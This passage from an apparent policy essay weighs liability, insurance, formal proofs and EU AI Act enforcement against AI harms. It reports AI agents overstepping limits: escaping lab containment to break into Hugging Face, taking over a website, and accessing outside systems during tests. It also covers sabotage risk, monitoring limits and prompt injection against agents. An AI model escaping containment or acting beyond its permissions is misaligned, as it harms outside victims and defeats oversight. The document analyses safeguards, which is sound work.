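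A negligence claim would avoid that difficulty, because Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI took too little care. The trial consultant Monroy argues in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has openly described the monitoring it did not run, which would help Hugging Face's claim.

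The intrusion disrupted OpenAI's work considerably, even without a court judgment. The company said it had paused AI training for two weeks (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The article appeared in August, six weeks before LASST sued, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of that month. The company may have feared lawsuits, but damage to its reputation, pressure from officials and its own alarm at the intrusion are at least as likely to explain the pause.

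### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission can act without waiting for a victim. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks including loss of control and cyberattacks. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, but Hugging Face would receive none of the money.

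OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Commission documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Anthropic is involved because one of its models gained access to three outside organisations during separate tests. The Commission's questions to leading developers include whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape, which is close to the specification a formal guarantee would have needed.

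The Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. This argument looks strongest for the internal prototype that did most of the damage, which OpenAI never meant to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI released the same month.

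Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. It might also point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI would reply that it planned a laboratory test and that the models left the laboratory against its wishes. If the exemption applies even then, the AI Act would do little about the risks of testing dangerous abilities, which can be greatest before release.

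Timing could cause another dispute, because the duties had applied for almost a year when the intrusion took place, but the Commission's enforcement powers only began about three weeks later, on August 2.

### How far the safeguards covered for one another

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it, so its own monitoring partly made up for the failure of OpenAI's isolation. Its self-hosted model then compensated for the refusals. Hugging Face has not yet recovered any of its losses through liability. It might still do so, but any claim would rely heavily on technical records: Hugging Face's log, OpenAI's report and the independent investigation.

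If the attacker had instead been a criminal using a private copy of an open-weight model, no developer would have had logs to search, and Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue. GLM-5.2 would still have been just as useful for analysing the attack. A potential victim therefore has more reason to rely on its own preparations than on compensation from an attacker it may never identify.

However, Hugging Face has its own AI specialists and powerful chips, and its staff know open-weight models better than almost anyone, so its success is weak evidence of how an ordinary hospital would cope. This matters to hospitals because agents under test have also reached health services. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal.

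The intrusion also can't show how often isolation fails, because nobody has published the number of comparable tests. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes an inquiry into an earlier incident in May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website. Counting the known incidents gives only a minimum, since they are the ones that a victim noticed or a developer disclosed.

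## Choosing a mix for narrow tools and for frontier models

When hosted models refused to help Hugging Face, it could use its own chips and specialists instead. Buyers without such resources have to choose their safeguards before anything goes wrong, and the right choice depends on the system. Four questions narrow the choice, each about a condition that at least one safeguard needs to work.

1. Can anyone specify the required behaviour? Without a specification there is nothing to prove, an arbitrator can't tell whether a vendor broke its promise, and an insurer can't tell when to pay.
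2. Can the liable party pay for the worst harm? If it can't, the prospect of a lawsuit deters it too little, and victims go partly unpaid.
3. Do the likely victims have a contract with the company responsible? Customers can negotiate, demand evidence or leave. Outsiders can usually do nothing until they have suffered a loss and found out who caused it.
4. Can the user run a model that is good enough for the task? If not, the user will depend on a provider, however good the contract is.

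| System | Specifiable behaviour? | Worst harm affordable? | Victims have a contract? | Good enough model to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance network | Mostly | Yes, with insurance | Passengers with the airline, nobody with the network's maker | Yes, on the aircraft |
| Mortgage-screening tool | Yes, as an error rate | Yes, with insurance | Lenders yes, rejected applicants no | Yes, for a large lender |
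| Customer-service chatbot | Only for facts such as prices and refunds | Usually | Yes, with the company that uses it | Yes |
| Personal agent | Only for limits on what it may do | Yes for purchases, not always for emails | The user yes, people it writes to no | Partly |
| Frontier model used only inside its developer | No | No | No | Only for the developer |

### A collision-avoidance network

The small aircraft networks described earlier are the best candidates for proof. Their required behaviour can be stated as a short list of properties, which the leading tools can check within minutes. The networks also run on the aircraft, so no provider can change them in flight.

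Proof matters even more because collisions are too rare for anyone to estimate the network's error rate by counting them. An insurer would have no useful loss record for the same reason, but insurance can still pay victims. If two aircraft with 200 people each collided and compensation averaged $3 million a person, the total would be $1.2 billion, which is within the range that aviation insurers cover.

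The recommended mix therefore relies first on proof, then on product liability and the airline's insurance. Its weakest point is that the network's inputs describe only one other aircraft. A proof can cover every position of that aircraft and still leave out another nearby, so a turn that avoids the first could lead towards the second. Engineers can simulate crowded airspace to look for such cases, and pilots should keep the authority to ignore the advice.

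### A mortgage-screening tool

MKIII, an American start-up with 11 employees, sells credit unions and community banks a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. According to Munich Re's *Case Study*, the model evaluates over 4,000 variables per borrower and learned from over 5 million loan records. Although nobody could write down in advance which applicants it should accept, a lender can still specify its behaviour numerically. For example, if the model predicts a 2% default rate for a group of borrowers, about 2% of them should default.

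The reinsurer Munich Re backs that number with insurance. Lucas explains in *AI makes mistakes?* that the policy pays if the default rate exceeds the model's prediction because of "excess errors" in the tool. It does not pay for extra defaults caused by interest rates, the wider economy or new regulation.

Suppose a credit union makes 1,000 loans and the model predicts 20 defaults, but 32 borrowers default. At other lenders, defaults on similar loans rose by a quarter because unemployment went up, which would explain 5 of the 12 extra defaults. The other 7 count as excess errors. If the credit union loses $60,000 on each default, it collects $420,000 from the insurer for those 7 and bears the $300,000 loss on the other 5 itself. The parties could easily disagree about how many defaults the economy explains. The excess could also be due to chance, since even with a flawless model, 32 or more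 defaults would occur about one time in ten when the true average was 25. The insurer has to allow for that in the premium.

Munich Re needs data to insure a model, but the model doesn't have to be especially accurate. Its AI specialist, Michael von Gablenz, told the Financial Times that it will cover error rates "from very low to high" and adjust the premium. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* describes a related product from Munich Re and Mosaic, with cover of up to €15 million. The underwriters compare a model's past predictions with what happened, then write a performance threshold into the policy. For example, a valuation tool might have to come within 10% of the final sale price, or a fraud detector catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

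The possible loss is also limited, because a lender can't lose much more than it lent. Lucas reports that MKIII's lenders paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions in cover, which MKIII said would support hundreds of millions in home loans. With 11 employees, MKIII could hardly promise that much cover on its own. Suppose the cover is $30 million, the loans total $300 million, and a lender loses 40% of each loan that defaults. The cover would run out only after excess errors caused defaults on $30 million ÷ 0.4 = $75 million of loans, a quarter of the total.

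Lenders don't buy this cover only for safety. MKIII's co-founder says its main value is that lenders can hold less capital against the loans.

A lender could also build its own model and insure it. Munich Re's *aiSelf* gives the example of a regional bank that replaces its property valuers with its own model. Munich Re reviews the model, then pays for losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. The cover does not require legal liability, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so insurance can compensate the bank for losses from a tool of this kind even though self-hosting leaves it no vendor to sue.

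The best mix here is insurance with a measured performance guarantee, plus human review of borderline cases. At MKIII, one person does this review for three hours a day. The mix is weakest at protecting applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects. They have no contract with MKIII, and the insurance pays nothing when the tool turns away a reliable borrower. The mistake doesn't show up in the loss record either, because someone who never got a loan can't show that they would have repaid it. An insurer worried about excess defaults might even prefer a tool that rejects more people. Munich Re sells separate cover for discrimination claims, but an applicant would first have to suspect discrimination and sue. Rejected applicants therefore depend mainly on anti-discrimination law and regulators who can inspect the lender's decisions.

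### A customer-service chatbot

A company that uses a chatbot can specify the facts that matter most to customers, such as prices and refund rules. An ordinary program can insert these facts from the company's database while the model writes the rest of the reply. If Air Canada had done this, its chatbot would have been much less likely to promise the wrong discount.

Most of the remaining protection should come from the company's own liability to its customers, because the company chooses the chatbot and can usually afford the claims. It can choose between a hosted model and its own server mainly on cost, though insurance may affect the choice. CSIS reports that the insurer AXA XL has an AI extension to its cyber policy that covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT. Insurers can inspect a company's controls more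 easily when the company runs the model itself.

This mix is weakest when each customer loses too little to complain. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a year and makes errors in 0.5% of them that cost the customer an average of $40. Customers lose $200,000 in total. If only one in 50 of them claims the money back, the company pays $4,000, so it has no financial reason to buy a $30,000 check that would prevent nearly all the errors. A class action or a consumer regulator could combine the small claims and make the check worth buying.

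A few conversations could also be far more serious, for instance if a customer mentions suicide. A price list doesn't help with these, so the company should have the chatbot hand them to a person. The handover will sometimes fail, because another model usually has to recognise when it is needed.

### A personal agent that can spend money and send email

Limits on an agent are easy to specify, even though nobody can specify what makes a purchase wise or an email tactful. A user could give the agent a prepaid card loaded with $300 a month, let it write only to existing contacts, and require approval for everything else. A program outside the model should enforce these limits, since a stranger's email might contain instructions that trick the model into ignoring them. Then the agent can't spend more than $300 a month, even if an attacker controls it completely.

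Such limits should provide most of the protection, because consumer terms like OpenAI's let the user claim very little. Banks often have to refund unauthorised payments, but they may treat an agent's payment as authorised if the user gave the agent the card.

Running the model at home would keep the user's email away from a model provider. However, the best open-weight models need far more hardware than most people own. Smaller models fit on a good personal computer, but they are probably easier to trick, and they still need the same limits.

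The weakest point is what the agent writes to people it is allowed to contact. A card limit would not have stopped the agent that agreed to a sponsorship in Davos, because it spent nothing at that moment. Requiring the user to approve only messages that mention money or make a commitment is more realistic than requiring approval for every email, because someone who has to approve 40 a day will soon stop reading them. Another model would have to identify those messages, and it would miss some.

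People who receive the emails have no contract with the developer and may have to sue the user, so a business that uses agents should check its insurance. CSIS describes advice that security chiefs look up how their policies define "user". If the term means only an employee or contractor, the policy might not cover damage by a rogue agent.

### A frontier model used only inside its developer

Developers use some models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release others. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. The most worrying internal use is having a model help design or train its successor.

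All four questions have unfavourable answers here. There are no customers who could notice a fault and leave, and the likely victims may not know the model exists. Self-hosting doesn't help them either, because the developer hosts the model.

There have been other incidents like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Soares reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that a Gemini model accessed the systems of three companies during one of Google's security tests. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or about 8%. The rate for ordinary internal work could be much lower.

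The developer should start with a containment barrier that does not depend on one product and have its most important part formally verified. It also needs a permission layer for agents that work on company systems, continuous monitoring, and outside testers with access to the weights. The compulsory mutual insurance discussed earlier would give rival developers a reason to check these safeguards.

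Even this mix is weak if the model's job requires dangerous access. A permission layer can keep a model off the internet, but a model that helps train its successor has to change the training code. No rule about which files it may edit can separate a useful change from sabotage. People can review the changes, but as models write more of the code, reviewers will understand less of it. Outsiders are in an even worse position because the developer controls nearly all the evidence.

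### Why narrow tools allow substitution and frontier models mostly do not

With a narrow tool, a second safeguard can add little once a good one is in place. Suppose a mortgage-screening tool would cause an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Insurance alone would repay 90% of it, and in-house review alone would prevent 90%. With both, review prevents $90,000 of losses and insurance repays 90% of the remaining $10,000, so together they are worth $99,000. The test for substitutes gives $99,000 − $90,000 − $90,000 = −$81,000. Once the lender has either safeguard, the other adds only $9,000 a year, so the lender can reasonably buy only the cheaper one.

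Suppose a frontier model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million a year. A containment barrier might prevent 30% of it, worth $30 million a year. Insurance of $300 million, the most that OpenAI reportedly had, would be worth 1% × $300 million = $3 million a year to victims on its own, or $2.1 million with the barrier. The test gives $32.1 million − $30 million − $3 million = −$0.9 million. Insurance keeps 70% of its value when the developer adds the barrier, compared with 10% for the mortgage tool. The safeguards barely replace each other because each leaves most of the harm neither prevented nor compensated. Even together, they leave $67.9 million of expected harm a year.

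Frontier models are also hard to insure because they change too quickly to build up a track record. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 after two months, but losses can take years to appear, as when a bad mortgage defaults. Munich Re's *aiSure™* describes its cover as suited to frequent, small losses, which supply plenty of data. Catastrophic losses would be large and rare, so insurers would have little data on them.

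Catalini and colleagues make a similar distinction. They place work that is cheap to automate in the "Safe Industrial Zone" if checking it is affordable, and in the "Runaway Risk Zone" if it is not. This is a better way to classify a task than by the model that performs it. A hospital that uses a frontier model with a fixed prompt to copy drug doses into a form can measure the model's errors and negotiate a guarantee, much as it could for a narrow tool. If the hospital lets the same model act freely on its network, that guarantee covers very little of what could go wrong.

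### Arguments for relying on one safeguard

#### Strict liability alone

Strict liability does not require anyone to specify safe behaviour. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, and it knows its own models better than any official does. Developers can also sell useful products without waiting for permission. For an insured mortgage tool, strict liability could be nearly sufficient.

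No developer could pay for a catastrophe, and Trout identifies other problems that would remain even if one could. One is that safety research is costly and competitors can copy the results. Suppose a new technique costs $30 million to develop and would reduce expected harm by $10 million at each of five developers. It is worth $50 million in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would save only $10 million, so none of them develops it.

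Trout also expects overconfidence in a young industry. A founder who badly underestimates a risk will skip worthwhile precautions, however rich the company is.

Competition can weaken liability as a deterrent for frontier developers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea. If they all want to slow down but none will do so alone, they probably fear falling behind more than being sued.

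Strict liability can also achieve less in practice than in theory. CSIS notes that the EU's 1985 product liability directive led to few cases and even fewer successful claims. The revised directive should help because it makes defects easier to prove. Strict liability is still worth having for frontier models, but it will work best for accidents whose damages the developer can afford to pay.

#### Open weights and local control

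Hugging Face's experience supports the case for local control. People who run their own models can also keep a version that works. Open weights let many independent researchers look for flaws, and they prevent a few companies from deciding who may use AI.

Most of these benefits go to the person who runs the model, while outsiders lose the protection of a provider's filters and monitoring. Flaws are also harder to correct in self-hosted models. The provider of a hosted model can fix a dangerous flaw for every customer on the same day. If 10,000 organisations run their own copies and 95% update within a month, 500 still have the flaw. A criminal may also keep the flaw on purpose.

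Local control is a good choice for a hospital with private records and a narrow task. It is much less convincing as a rule for every model, especially for models that can break into other people's computers. Supporters fairly point out that defenders need those models too. That is a good reason to give hospitals and other likely targets early access, but it does not show that everyone should have the weights on the day a model is released.

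#### Only provable systems

Some harm is irreversible, and a proof can prevent it without anyone first having to learn from an accident. Some producers, such as drug makers, already have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. AI has also made proofs much easier to produce, so a rule requiring them, which seemed impossible in 2024, is easier to imagine now.

If governments applied this rule to all AI today, they would ban most useful systems, including the record summariser, because nobody can specify everything a good summary must contain. The ban could itself cause harm. If a summariser made a serious error in 2% of summaries and the doctors who would otherwise write them made one in 3%, a ban would cause 1,000 more serious errors for every 100,000 summaries.

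Vendors would also have a strong reason to prove something easy. For example, a proof that every summary has fewer than 500 words would be nearly worthless. A rule about deployment might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was still testing the models.

A narrower rule is more promising. Governments could require proof only of properties that people already know how to specify, for example that an agent cannot exceed its spending limit or that one small program controls every connection to the internet. They could add more properties as specifications improve. Other safeguards would have to address failures that are hard to specify, such as tasteless emails and bad summaries.

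### What no mix covers

Some people remain unprotected however well a buyer chooses safeguards. A rejected mortgage applicant may never learn that the AI system made a mistake, and the victim of an anonymous attacker has nobody to sue. The largest uncovered risk is a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. The damage could exceed all the money available for compensation, and the cause might be behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid. Private contracts can do little about this risk because the people who would be harmed have no part in negotiating them.

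A regulator can act for those people before they suffer any harm. Since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to do this for general-purpose models. Its AI Office treats discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If those are not enough, it has stronger powers, which Christoph (2026) sets out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*:

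1. It can demand documents, such as test reports and summaries of training data.
2. If the documents are insufficient, or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API or to the source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

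The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet.

These powers fill gaps in private safeguards. The Commission can act without a contract with the developer and without an injured claimant, and it can look for a danger that no specification mentions. Constantin reports that its October requests also covered outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. A customer with standard terms could not have compelled developers to answer those requests.

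The EU has postponed some of its rules for narrow tools. Its requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many credit-scoring tools, will now apply from December 2, 2027. If such a tool wrongly rejects an applicant before then, the applicant will have to rely on older laws.

#### Models that never reach the market

It is unclear how far the EU's powers extend to a model that its developer uses only internally. The duties normally begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says internal use can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

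The Act's explanatory text, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces in *Recital 97*, goes further by always applying the relevant duties to models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models. But it also excludes models that a developer uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping. The Commission could rely on the sentence about systemic risk, and a developer on the one about research.

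Pistillo suggests a way to reconcile them. The Act would not cover research and testing done before a developer starts using a model internally, but it would cover internal use unless the developer had built and used the model solely for scientific research. The Act could then apply to a model that helps a developer's European staff with legal work. A model used only to help train its successor is a harder case, because the developer would call that research. California avoids much of this argument because SB 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

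#### Limits of the Commission's powers

Even if the Act applies, some of the Commission's strongest measures have little effect on certain models. The Commission can't withdraw a model from the market if it was never on it, so it would have to rely on required safety measures and fines. It also can't recall open weights from the computers of people who have already downloaded them.

Evaluators face the same technical limits as everyone else. They can show that a model is able to attack software, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot show that it has no hidden objective. The Commission may have to decide whether to restrict a model without knowing whether it has such an objective.

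The AI Office also has few people for the job. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Political pressure could also slow the office down. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

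The Commission's most useful power may be its ability to make a developer's commitments legally binding when the developer offers them to reduce a systemic risk. OpenAI, for example, adopted its new network controls voluntarily and could weaken them if they slowed down research. If OpenAI let outside experts test the controls and offered them as a formal commitment, which the Commission then made binding, OpenAI could be fined for weakening them.
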